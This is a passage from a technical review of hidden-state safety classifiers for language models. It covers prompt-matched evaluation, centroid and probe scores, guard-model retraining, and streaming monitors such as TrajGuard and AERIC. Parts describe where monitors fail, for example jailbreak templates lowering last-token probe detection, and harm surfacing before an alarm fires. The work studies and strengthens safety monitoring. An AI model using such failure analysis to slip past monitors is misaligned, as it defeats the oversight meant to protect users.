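No test prompt appeared in the training data, but scores based on the prompt alone still reached an AUROC of up to 0.83. Matching safe and unsafe responses by prompt removed nearly all of this signal. The prompt-only AUROC on PKU-SafeRLHF is exactly 0.5 because each matched pair has one safe and one unsafe response, which receive the same score. BeaverTails prompts can have more responses of one kind than the other, which probably explains the small signal that remains there.

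Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, found the same pattern in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt averaged an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on a mixed collection of safe and unsafe reasoning. On pairs that shared a prompt, the best probe on a hidden state from before the reasoning scored 0.500. In two other comparisons, where the safe and unsafe reasoning came from different datasets, probes on the first or second token of the reasoning reached 0.995 to 1.000. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to differences in source or format.

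### Controls for the wording

Responses to the same prompt can still differ in length, tone and vocabulary. A simple check is to train a classifier on these surface features alone and compare its performance with that of the representations. Zhang and colleagues did this on 46 test pairs:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.500 |
| Hidden state at an early reasoning token | 0.698 |
| Length of the reasoning | 0.826 |
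| Words in the reasoning (TF-IDF) | 0.966 |

TF-IDF describes a text by how often each word occurs, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The comparison favours the surface features, because they come from the whole chain of thought, while the probe uses one token near its start. With so few pairs, the probe's AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.05. The table still shows that a prompt-matched test can be easy, since a classifier that only counts words gets an almost perfect score on this one.

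Word counts are a strong baseline for prompts too. Mishra and colleagues compared TF-IDF word counts with Latent Guard, which uses a model's hidden states. At each layer, Latent Guard takes the hidden state's cosine similarity to a harmful centroid and subtracts its cosine similarity to a harmless one, then averages the differences over all layers. On reworded prompts, TF-IDF ranked prompts by harmfulness better than Latent Guard did for all 15 models.

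The most direct example of uncontrolled wording is a system that chooses between answers to the same prompt. Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, passed hidden states for the prompt and each answer through a small trained network, then selected the answer whose output vector had the highest cosine with the prompt's. The network learns which answers should end up close to the prompt, so the cosine does not measure how close the original hidden states are. Given one safe and one harmful answer, the system chose the safe one in 88% to 90% of cases on each of three datasets, averaged over three models. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it chose correctly in 77% to 86% of cases.

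Du and colleagues held the prompt fixed but used words such as "Sorry" and "unable" to identify safe answers, and "sure" and "certainly" to identify harmful ones. A search for those words would therefore reproduce the labels almost perfectly, so the result can't show whether the hidden states contain information about harm beyond refusal and stock phrases.

### Ranking a pair and setting a threshold

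Even a score that ranks every pair correctly may be a poor classifier. Suppose a score gives these values, with higher meaning more unsafe:

| Prompt | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 6 |

The unsafe response scores higher than the safe one for both prompts, but a threshold low enough to flag both unsafe responses would also flag the safe response to the second prompt. Accuracy on pairs is 100%, while the AUROC over all four responses is 0.75. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes this problem for probes that must separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. Even if a probe scores each harmful request above its harmless partner, lowering a common threshold to catch more harmful requests can block more harmless ones.

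Pair accuracy is enough to evaluate a classifier that chooses the safest of several candidate answers, but a classifier that screens one response at a time needs a threshold that works across prompts.

### Why safe examples alone do not show where harm lies

Kadadekar applied these controls to a simple one-class score, a response's cosine similarity to the centroid of known safe responses. A detector for sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt) already uses this score, but the triggered responses in that work were about different topics from the safe ones, which makes them easy to separate.

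Scale every representation $z$ to unit length, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ be the means of the safe and unsafe responses. The score is

$$f(z) = \frac{\mu_S^\top z}{\lVert\mu_S\rVert}$$

and the average score of safe responses minus that of unsafe ones is

$$\Delta = \lVert\mu_S\rVert - \frac{\mu_S^\top\mu_U}{\lVert\mu_S\rVert}$$

This gap can be negative, which means that unsafe responses are on average more similar to the safe centroid than safe responses are. For example, if the safe mean is (0.6, 0) and the unsafe mean is (0.7, 0.3), the score is the first coordinate. It averages 0.6 for safe responses and 0.7 for unsafe ones, so the gap is −0.1.

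Unsafe responses can be closer to the safe centroid than safe responses are if the safe responses scatter widely around the centroid's direction and the unsafe responses cluster near it. The safe responses do vary more in direction here. The mean of a set of unit vectors is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions, and the safe mean has length 0.6 while the unsafe mean has length about 0.76.

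Kadadekar proves that collecting more safe examples cannot settle the matter. Let $e$ be the unit vector that points towards the safe mean, and keep that mean at $0.6e$. Now imagine two worlds in which every unsafe response lies at either $e$ or $-e$:

| | Share at $e$ | Share at $-e$ | Unsafe mean | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 75% | 25% | $0.5e$ | +0.1 |
| Second world | 85% | 15% | $0.7e$ | −0.1 |

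The safe responses are identical in both worlds, so we can't tell from them which world is real. The argument works for any safe mean with a length strictly between 0 and 1. If that length is $m$, an unsafe mean of $ne$ gives a gap of $m - n$, which can be positive or negative.

The same result holds for Euclidean distance from the safe centroid if the representations have unit length, since

$$\lVert z-\mu_S\rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert\mu_S\rVert^2 - 2\mu_S^\top z$$

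Only the last term depends on the response, so the distance and the cosine rank responses identically.

A difference-of-means direction avoids the problem because it uses both classes. In the first example, the vector from the unsafe mean to the safe mean is (−0.1, −0.3). Dot products with this vector average −0.06 for safe responses and −0.16 for unsafe ones, a gap of 0.10. In general, the gap equals $\lVert\mu_S-\mu_U\rVert^2$, so the safe average is never below the unsafe one, but the AUROC could still be low.

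### Kadadekar's audit of response scores

Safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt can lie apart. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) includes plots each showing 1,024 responses to a single prompt. The unsafe responses mostly occupy their own region, though they overlap more with the safe ones for one of the prompts. The paper gives no classification scores for these plots, but the audit provides such scores on a larger scale.

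Kadadekar used three datasets. Kadadekar kept BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one response of each kind, including 1,743 pairs for testing. People labelled the responses in both datasets. A jury of language models labelled the third, Aegis 2.0, and its safe and unsafe responses follow different prompts, so Kadadekar treats it only as supporting evidence.

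Kadadekar used four models to turn each response into a vector, leaving out the prompt. They were the sentence-embedding models MiniLM and mpnet and two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the Qwen2.5 models, Kadadekar averaged the final-layer hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models. Length, refusal phrases and style do not depend on the model, so they have one value each.

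| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Stock refusal phrase at the start | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

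Similarity to the safe centroid was almost useless for detecting unsafe responses on the two human-labelled datasets. On Aegis, unsafe responses usually scored as safer than safe ones. Performance differed significantly from chance in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, and in six of those seven it was below chance. Reversing the score would help on Aegis but not on BeaverTails, and deciding whether to reverse it requires unsafe examples.

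On the same vectors, the difference-of-means direction performed above chance in all twelve combinations. So the representations do contain information that separates safe from unsafe responses to the same prompt. But the separation is much weaker than in tests without matched prompts, where AUROCs above 0.9 are common.

Style could also explain part of the result. The twelve style features include length, punctuation, list formatting and vocabulary variety, and on the human-labelled datasets the difference-of-means direction beat the style baseline by only 0.03 to 0.10. Logistic regression on the vectors is the fairer comparison, since Kadadekar trained the style baseline the same way. It beat the baseline by 0.07 to 0.13 on BeaverTails and 0.09 to 0.20 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Twelve features cannot describe every aspect of style, so these gaps are an upper limit on what the vectors add beyond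 style.

Refusals explain little of the result. At most 5.1% of safe responses and 2.0% of unsafe ones began with a stock refusal phrase, and removing those responses changed the AUROC of the two centroid-based scores by no more than 0.015. The audit is therefore better evidence about harm than Xu's test, in which every safe response was a refusal. However, the phrase search would miss refusals worded differently.

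The direction also transferred between PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. When fitted on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on BeaverTails, it had an AUROC of 0.608 to 0.641, slightly higher than the direction fitted on BeaverTails itself, perhaps because PKU-SafeRLHF supplied about twice as many training responses. When fitted on BeaverTails and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, it had an AUROC of 0.648 to 0.698. A direction that depended on quirks of one dataset would not transfer this well, but the same research group built both datasets, so they may share some quirks. Directions fitted on Aegis reached only 0.532 to 0.579 on the other two datasets.

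Embedding the prompt together with the response worsened the results of a score that compared cosines with the safe and unsafe centroids. Results fell from 0.591–0.622 to 0.558–0.610 on BeaverTails, and by 0.03 to 0.07 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A matched test uses the same prompt for both labels, so the prompt adds mostly noise to a linear score. Joint encoding might still help if it keeps only the response's hidden states.

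Logistic regression outperformed the difference-of-means direction by 0.04 to 0.11. One likely reason is that it can give noisy directions less weight. The Mahalanobis rule in prototype moderation does this too, but Kadadekar did not test it, so its performance on matched responses is unknown.

Kadadekar also limits the negative result to cosine similarity with a single centroid. The result does not cover detectors that model the covariance of safe examples, such as the whitening detector or the Mahalanobis distance that Feng and colleagues added to a guard model. The logical point still applies to these detectors, because safe examples alone cannot rule out unsafe responses that lie unusually close to the centre, whichever distance is used. The audit's AUROCs do not show how often this happens with Mahalanobis distance, so it would have to be measured.

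### Safe responses accepted at a fixed error rate

The audit also tested the scores as a filter that lets through only responses that look safe enough. Kadadekar set each threshold on separate validation data so that the filter would accept at most 5% of unsafe responses, then measured what share of safe responses it accepted:

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe centroid | 3.7–8.2% | 3.9–6.1% | 0.4–4.5% |
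| Difference of means | 6.7–9.5% | 15.3–26.3% | 18.9–29.1% |

A random score would accept about 5% of both safe and unsafe responses, so the safe centroid was again close to useless. The difference-of-means direction was clearly better on two datasets, but even at its best it would block about 71% of safe responses, and on BeaverTails it would block more than 90%. Kadadekar therefore recommends using these scores for diagnosis rather than filtering.

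Pair accuracy makes the results look better than AUROC or the acceptance rate does. With MiniLM vectors, the difference-of-means direction scored the safe response higher in 73.1% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, but its AUROC was 0.668 and it accepted 17.0% of safe responses. Differences between prompts shift both scores in a pair, which does not affect pair accuracy but makes a common threshold less effective.

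### Unlabelled responses as a reference

Unsafe examples can be hard to collect, so Kadadekar tested whether a mixture of unlabelled responses could replace them. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is unsafe, its mean is $\mu_M = (1-\pi)\mu_S + \pi\mu_U$, and therefore

$$\mu_S - \mu_M = \pi(\mu_S - \mu_U)$$

The vector from the mixture's mean to the safe mean points in the same direction as the vector from the unsafe mean to the safe mean, but it is shorter. In the earlier example, the full difference between the unsafe and safe means is (−0.1, −0.3). With a half-unsafe mixture, the difference is (−0.05, −0.15), and with 5% unsafe it is (−0.005, −0.015). A sampling error of 0.02 in either mean would be larger than this last difference.

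The real data behaved much as the formula suggests. The table gives the AUROC when the mixture came from a separate set of prompts:

| Reference for the safe mean | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled responses (57%, 51% and 29% unsafe) | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Mixture with 5% unsafe responses | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| Labelled unsafe responses (105, 634 and 80) | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

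With the natural mixture, the score recovered most of the difference-of-means performance on the human-labelled datasets and part of it on Aegis. With 5% unsafe responses, it was near chance. The safe responses in the two samples also differed, and the distance between their means was 0.6 to 1.4 times the distance between the safe and unsafe means. As the unsafe share shrinks, the signal shrinks too, but the error from this difference stays the same size.

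Unsafe responses usually make up far less than 5% of real traffic, so an unlabelled sample of it would be a poor reference. A small labelled set is more useful. For instance, 80 unsafe responses from Aegis gave almost the same AUROC as all the labelled training data.

### How much text classifiers depend on the prompt

Two recent studies of classifiers that take text as input show how strong the prompt confound can be and how developers can reduce it. The studies do not test distances or angles between representations, so they are not direct evidence about geometric features.

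*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* collected responses from seven models to the same 6,000 prompts. Of the 41,944 responses with usable labels, 3.66% were harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on only 50.5% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Most of the disagreements were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious.

The study fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full responses, then tested them with and without the response. The table gives the AUPRC, for which chance is about 0.036:

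| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

Llama Guard scored low without the response, but the other four classifiers reached 0.38 to 0.51 with the same prompts, so its score does not show that the prompts contained almost no information about the labels. Llama Guard had learned to rely on the response, and without one it flagged almost everything at its usual threshold. Withholding an input shows how much a trained classifier depends on that input. Measuring how much the prompt can predict would require training a classifier on prompts alone, which this study did not do.

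Only 509 prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Flagging every response to those prompts would catch all 1,535 harmful responses among about 3,560 flags, for a precision of 43% and an F1 of 0.60. The four classifiers that worked from the prompt were already close to that score, with an F1 of 0.53 or 0.54 on the test set. To do much better, a classifier needs information about the particular model's response. Exactly one model gave a harmful response to 159 of the prompts, and all seven gave harmful responses to only 18.

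The remaining 491 or so prompts have both safe and harmful responses, so they could be used to test geometric features with the prompt held fixed. But the safe and harmful responses would come from different models, so a classifier might learn to recognise a model's writing style instead of harmful content, especially since Gemma models produced harmful responses more than twice as often as Llama or Qwen models.

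### Training on matched pairs

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that its guard model depends strongly on the prompt. The model outputs a probability of harm after every token of a response, so an application can stop the response partway through. The probability comes from a linear layer on the final hidden state, but training changes the whole network, so the model is a text classifier and not a probe on a fixed model.

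The first version of the guard was trained on 478,532 responses. Among the unsafe ones, 97.8% were harmful from the first token. The correct label therefore almost always stayed the same throughout a response, and the guard could predict it at the start from little more than the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues tested this on 332 pairs. Each had one prompt, an unsafe response that became harmful partway through, and a safe response that never did:

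| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Unsafe only (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Safe only | 0% |

The guard gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of pairs. It typically first flagged the unsafe responses 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later version, the score at the first response token averaged 0.59 for safe responses that the guard went on to flag and 0.24 for other safe responses. A difference this early must come mainly from the prompt.

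The guard flagged only the unsafe response in about 46 pairs and never flagged only the safe one. Lenin and colleagues take the absence of the second result as further evidence that the guard was judging the prompt, since a guard that read the responses would sometimes flag only the safe one. This argument is weak because a guard that used only the prompt would give both responses in a pair the same verdict. The guard's score seems to have reflected some accurate information about the response, but usually not enough to outweigh the prompt at a fixed threshold. The test was also unusually hard for this guard because its training data contained few responses that turned harmful partway through.

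To correct the problem, Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses. Each safe response had an unsafe counterpart with the same prompt and similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe responses began with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The final model averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy.

| Measure over six benchmarks | Before | After |
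|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Safe responses flagged | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Unsafe responses missed | 30.2% | 19.5% |

The number of false positives fell by 38%. F1 rose most on XSTest-Response (17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (13.0), where many safe responses follow prompts that sound harmful, so a guard that stopped relying on the prompt should improve there. But Lenin and colleagues designed the new training data partly from the first guard's errors on these benchmarks, so some of the gain may not extend to other data, even though they screened out copies of the test examples.

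Two earlier attempts show why the details of the pairing matter. In one, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false-positive rate but reduced recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, the safe and unsafe responses in each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the guard learning to recognise which model wrote each response. A prompt-matched test can therefore be misleading if the safe and unsafe responses come from different models.

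Averaging the weights undid some of the correction. In an earlier round of training, the retrained copy alone detected 72.6% of harmful passages that began partway through a response, while the average of the two models detected 47.6%. However, the retrained copy had a lower F1 on the benchmarks, at 76.3 compared with 81.0 for the average.

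## Measurements at different layers and moments of generation

A language model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a safety classifier can measure distances and projections in thousands of places. Most of the tests described so far used one layer, and either a single token or an average over tokens. Timing also limits what a measurement can detect. Before the response begins, a classifier can only judge the prompt or predict what the model will do, and some attacks take effect after the model has read the prompt. During the response, the hidden states also reflect the words written so far.

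### Three margins at every layer

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) measured where the last token of a prompt lies relative to safe and unsafe examples at every layer of a model. Their method classifies prompts before the model responds, so it cannot tell a harmful response from a harmless one to the same prompt.

At each layer, the method computes three margins. Unlike most scores in this report, a margin is positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side.

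- The centroid margin is the distance to the unsafe centroid minus the distance to the safe one.
- The neighbour margin is the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe examples minus the average to the eight nearest safe ones.
- The linear margin is the output of a linear probe trained on that layer.

A model with 32 layers thus gives three profiles of 32 numbers each. Thirteen features summarise each profile, which makes 39 in total, and logistic regression combines them. Seven of the thirteen mainly describe position, such as the final margin, the lowest margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two describe movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next. The other four describe the profile's shape, such as the first layer at which it crosses zero. Two invented profiles over four layers show how position and movement can differ:

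| Feature | Margins 4, 3, 2, 1 | Margins −2, −2, −2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final margin | 1 | −2 |
| Share of layers on the unsafe side | 0% | 100% |
| Total movement towards the unsafe side | 3 | 0 |

The first prompt moves steadily towards the unsafe side but never reaches it. The second is on the unsafe side throughout and doesn't move.

Sim and Park tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts from seven safety benchmarks. The table gives averages over the nine models, including recall at three false-positive rates:

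| Method | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means projections, all layers | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| Linear probe, best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Neural network on changes between layers | 0.945 | 35.8% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Linear probes, all layers | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% |

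Geometry-Lite improved on the best single layer by only 0.014 in AUROC, but by 6 to 8 points in recall. It performed about as well as the simpler method of combining one linear probe score per layer. The 39 features are therefore more useful for analysis, where researchers can remove them group by group, than for improving detection.

Geometry-Lite's advantage over the best single layer shrank on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat, which Sim and Park had designated as hard before comparing the methods. AUROC was 0.883 for Geometry-Lite and 0.868 for the best single layer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the extra layers hardly helped: Geometry-Lite caught 20.6% of harmful prompts and the best single layer caught 20.0%. The labels may explain part of the difficulty. The same prompt in BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF can have both safe and unsafe responses, so if the prompt labels derive from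 the response labels, no prompt classifier could reproduce them all.

### Position matters more than movement between layers

Sim and Park trained the classifier on each group of features separately to find out which features help it detect unsafe outputs. The table gives the AUROC. For the last two columns, they left one benchmark out of the training data and tested on it.

| Features | Number | All prompts | Hard benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks | Hard unseen benchmarks |
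|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 21 | 0.954 | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Movement | 6 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| Shape | 12 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.690 |
| Position and movement | 27 | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.823 |
| All | 39 | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

Position features alone did as well as all 39 features. Adding movement features changed the AUROC by at most 0.002, though on the hard unseen benchmarks it raised recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 29.8% to 30.4%. Staying on the unsafe side across many layers is the best sign that a prompt is harmful.

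However, this does not mean that movement contains no information, because the two kinds of feature overlap. The final margin equals the first margin plus all the changes in between:

$$m_L = m_1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(m_{\ell+1}-m_\ell)$$

If prompts start with similar margins, the final position is mostly accumulated movement. One of the seven position features is itself the average change from the first layer to the last. The comparison therefore shows only that movement adds almost nothing once position is known.

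On the hard unseen benchmarks, the changes between late layers separated safe from unsafe prompts only about 12% as well as the late margins did, relative to the spread within each class. Some of this gap is expected, because a single step should separate the classes less well than the total. If a margin were the sum of 32 independent, equally informative steps, one step would have $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 18%, of the total's separation.

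The neural network in the first table received the full change in the hidden state at each layer and scored 0.945. This result doesn't isolate movement either, because a network can add up the changes to recover position.

### Class means on unfamiliar benchmarks

Which reference a margin uses also matters, especially on unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes had a clear advantage over difference-of-means projections when the training and test prompts came from the same seven benchmarks. That advantage disappeared on average when Sim and Park tested each benchmark without training on it:

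| Unseen benchmark | Best single layer | Difference of means, all layers | Linear probes, all layers | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
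| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

A version of Geometry-Lite that uses only the centroid margin shows the same trade-off. Its AUROC on familiar benchmarks was 0.883, far below the full method's 0.955. On the three hard benchmarks, when neither version was trained on them, its AUROC was higher (0.837 versus 0.821), and it caught more of the harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate (37.5% versus 29.1%).

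A likely reason is that a trained probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, including directions that reflect quirks of particular benchmarks. On the training data for the hard cases, the separation between the classes, relative to the spread within them, was 2.80 for the linear margin and 1.05 for the centroid margin. On the unseen benchmark, the linear margin lost most of its separation, falling to 0.85, which was fairly close to the centroid margin's 0.96.

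The evidence that class means transfer better to hard benchmarks also comes from only one of them, ToxicChat. Difference-of-means projections averaged 0.839 on the three hard benchmarks, compared with 0.821 for Geometry-Lite, but they did worse on BeaverTails and about equally well on PKU-SafeRLHF. Outside these three, the projections did much better on JBB-Behaviors and much worse on DoNotAnswer. These results therefore don't show which method would work better on a new source of prompts.

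### What the last token of a prompt misses

All of these measurements use the last token of the prompt. That token can draw on the whole text, but its hidden state may not keep all of that information in a form a given probe can detect. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this with probes modelled on SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe on the last prompt token to detect harmful prompts and activates a refusal-producing component only when the probe detects one.

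Doda trained the probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. The main test used the same held-out harmful requests twice, first as written and then inside jailbreak templates:

| Prompts flagged by the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

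The requests are identical in both conditions, so the templates must cause the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the requests but would also raise the already high false-positive rates.

The probes first reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers, which might discard too much. Increasing this to 1,024 improved Llama's result from 72.2% to 78.0%, barely changed Mistral's and made OLMo 3's worse. Doda therefore measured what share of a direction's squared length lies within the 64-dimensional subspace that a probe can detect. The share was 9% to 13% for the direction from harmless to plainly harmful prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would have about 1.6%, so the probes could detect almost nothing of whatever distinguishes the missed jailbreaks.

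Within that subspace, the direction from missed to caught jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with the direction from harmless to plainly harmful prompts. The probes seem to catch a jailbreak to the extent that the representation at its last token still resembles that of a plainly harmful prompt.

Scoring earlier tokens appears at first to catch the jailbreaks that the probe misses at the last token. Doda could locate the original request in 87 of the missed jailbreaks for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo 3. In all of them, the probe's score rose above its threshold somewhere in the request but fell again by the last token.

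This evidence is weak because the probes also gave high scores to tokens in harmless text. Classifying prompts by their highest token score flagged 100% of the jailbreaks and 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts. On Llama, harmless prompts had an average maximum score of 0.998 but an average last-token score of 0.229. One reason is that Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. Another is that a false alarm on any single token flags the whole prompt. If each token had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 200-token prompt would have an 87% chance of being flagged.

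A better method uses the whole sequence. Doda reduced each token's hidden state to its 64 leading components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which produces vectors from its own Gaussian. The score is the average difference in log-likelihood per token:

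$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_1,\dots,z_T) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_1,\dots,z_T)\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the reduced vector of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Doda fitted both models and set the threshold without using any jailbreaks:

| Prompts flagged by the sequence method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jailbreaks | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
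| Jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

Detection improved and false positives fell on all three models, so the earlier tokens hold usable information, though some of it may not be about harm. Jailbreak templates are long and unusual in style, and unfamiliar text could happen to be more probable under the harmful model. Placing harmless requests in the same templates would test this. The comparison also doesn't show that token order matters, since the Gaussians alone describe where the tokens lie. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis of the last-token probe, not as a finished detector.

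### Distances followed during the response

*TrajGuard* applies distances to the response while the model writes it. The reference sets for its benign and malicious Gaussians, described earlier, are 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions rather than responses, because many models refuse malicious instructions and so produce few harmful responses to learn from. The detector then works as follows:

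1. At each of eight selected layers, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the newest token to the benign centroid, minus the squared distance to the malicious one. A larger value means that the token lies closer to the malicious region.
2. It averages these values over the last eight tokens, leaving out extremes, and then over the layers. Call the result $a_t$.
3. It updates a running score, $p_t = \alpha a_t + (1-\alpha)p_{t-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old values fade.
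4. If the score reaches the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. A language model, by default the same one that is writing the response, then judges the prompt and the response so far.
5. If the verdict is unsafe, the response ends there. If it is safe, the score resets and the model continues.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. If $a_t$ takes the values 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, the running score is 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and the alarm comes at the fifth token. A single spike of 8 surrounded by zeros gives running scores of 4, 2, 1 and no alarm. The rule filters out brief anomalies but takes longer to detect real ones.

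The tests covered twelve kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, according to GPT-4o:

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's reported defence rate of 95% is the share of attacks that failed. About 35% would have failed without any defence, so TrajGuard prevented roughly 92% of those that would have succeeded. The guard models had less information because they screened only the prompts, but Qwen3Guard still came close to TrajGuard on average and did slightly better on Mistral.

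TrajGuard raised most alarms after 18 to 33 tokens, but needed an average of 86 for the kind of attack it was slowest to detect. By then the model may already have shown the user part of a harmful answer. TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna, compared with about 40 for the guard models.

The reported false-positive rate of 1.5% is an increase over the refusals that occur without any defence, which for Vicuna on XSTest were already 37.0% of harmless prompts. The small increase also depends on the language-model judge. In a test on Vicuna with harmless prompts, stopping the response at every alarm from the distances raised the false-positive rate by 18.4 points, while the full system raised it by only 1.0. The distances therefore produce many false alarms, most of which the judge rejects. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the distances gave the same false-positive rate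 but added about 750 milliseconds per response instead of 190. That comparison does not include attack success, so it shows that the distances save time but not that they find attacks a periodic check would miss.

*TrajGuard* also reports that the scores for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign prompts at the end of the prompt. The jailbreak scores then rose as the model wrote its answer, almost immediately for Vicuna and after more than 37 tokens for Llama 2. A score that only recognised the prompt should already have been high at the start, so this is some evidence that hidden states during the response add information. But the jailbreak and benign responses were about different subjects, and the score could be responding to the subject, which becomes plain in the answer even if the prompt disguised it. This would also explain the alarms on harmless XSTest prompts. Comparing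 safe and unsafe responses to the same jailbreak would be a better test.

### Trained scores during the response

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that comes closer to such a test, because part of its training uses safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. At every response token, it combines three linear scores. The first predicts whether harmful text will begin soon. The second looks for signs of safe, supportive advice and lowers the total. The third scores the difference between the token's hidden state $h_t$ and a summary vector $p$ of the prompt:

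$$r_t = w^\top(h_t - p) + b$$

A running average smooths the total, much as in TrajGuard.

Training pushes the third score higher for the unsafe response than for the safe one. Within a pair, however, the prompt vector cancels:

$$w^\top(h^{\text{unsafe}} - p) - w^\top(h^{\text{safe}} - p) = w^\top(h^{\text{unsafe}} - h^{\text{safe}})$$

The weights are therefore the same as they would be without subtracting the prompt. When the monitor is in use, the subtraction only shifts all scores for a given prompt by the same amount, as with the difference vectors described earlier. This shift could make a single threshold work better across prompts.

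The table gives the AUROC on two sets of responses whose harm is often implicit, using hidden states from Qwen3 8B:

| Scores included | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coming harm | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Coming harm and safe advice | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text classifier | 0.683 | 0.822 |

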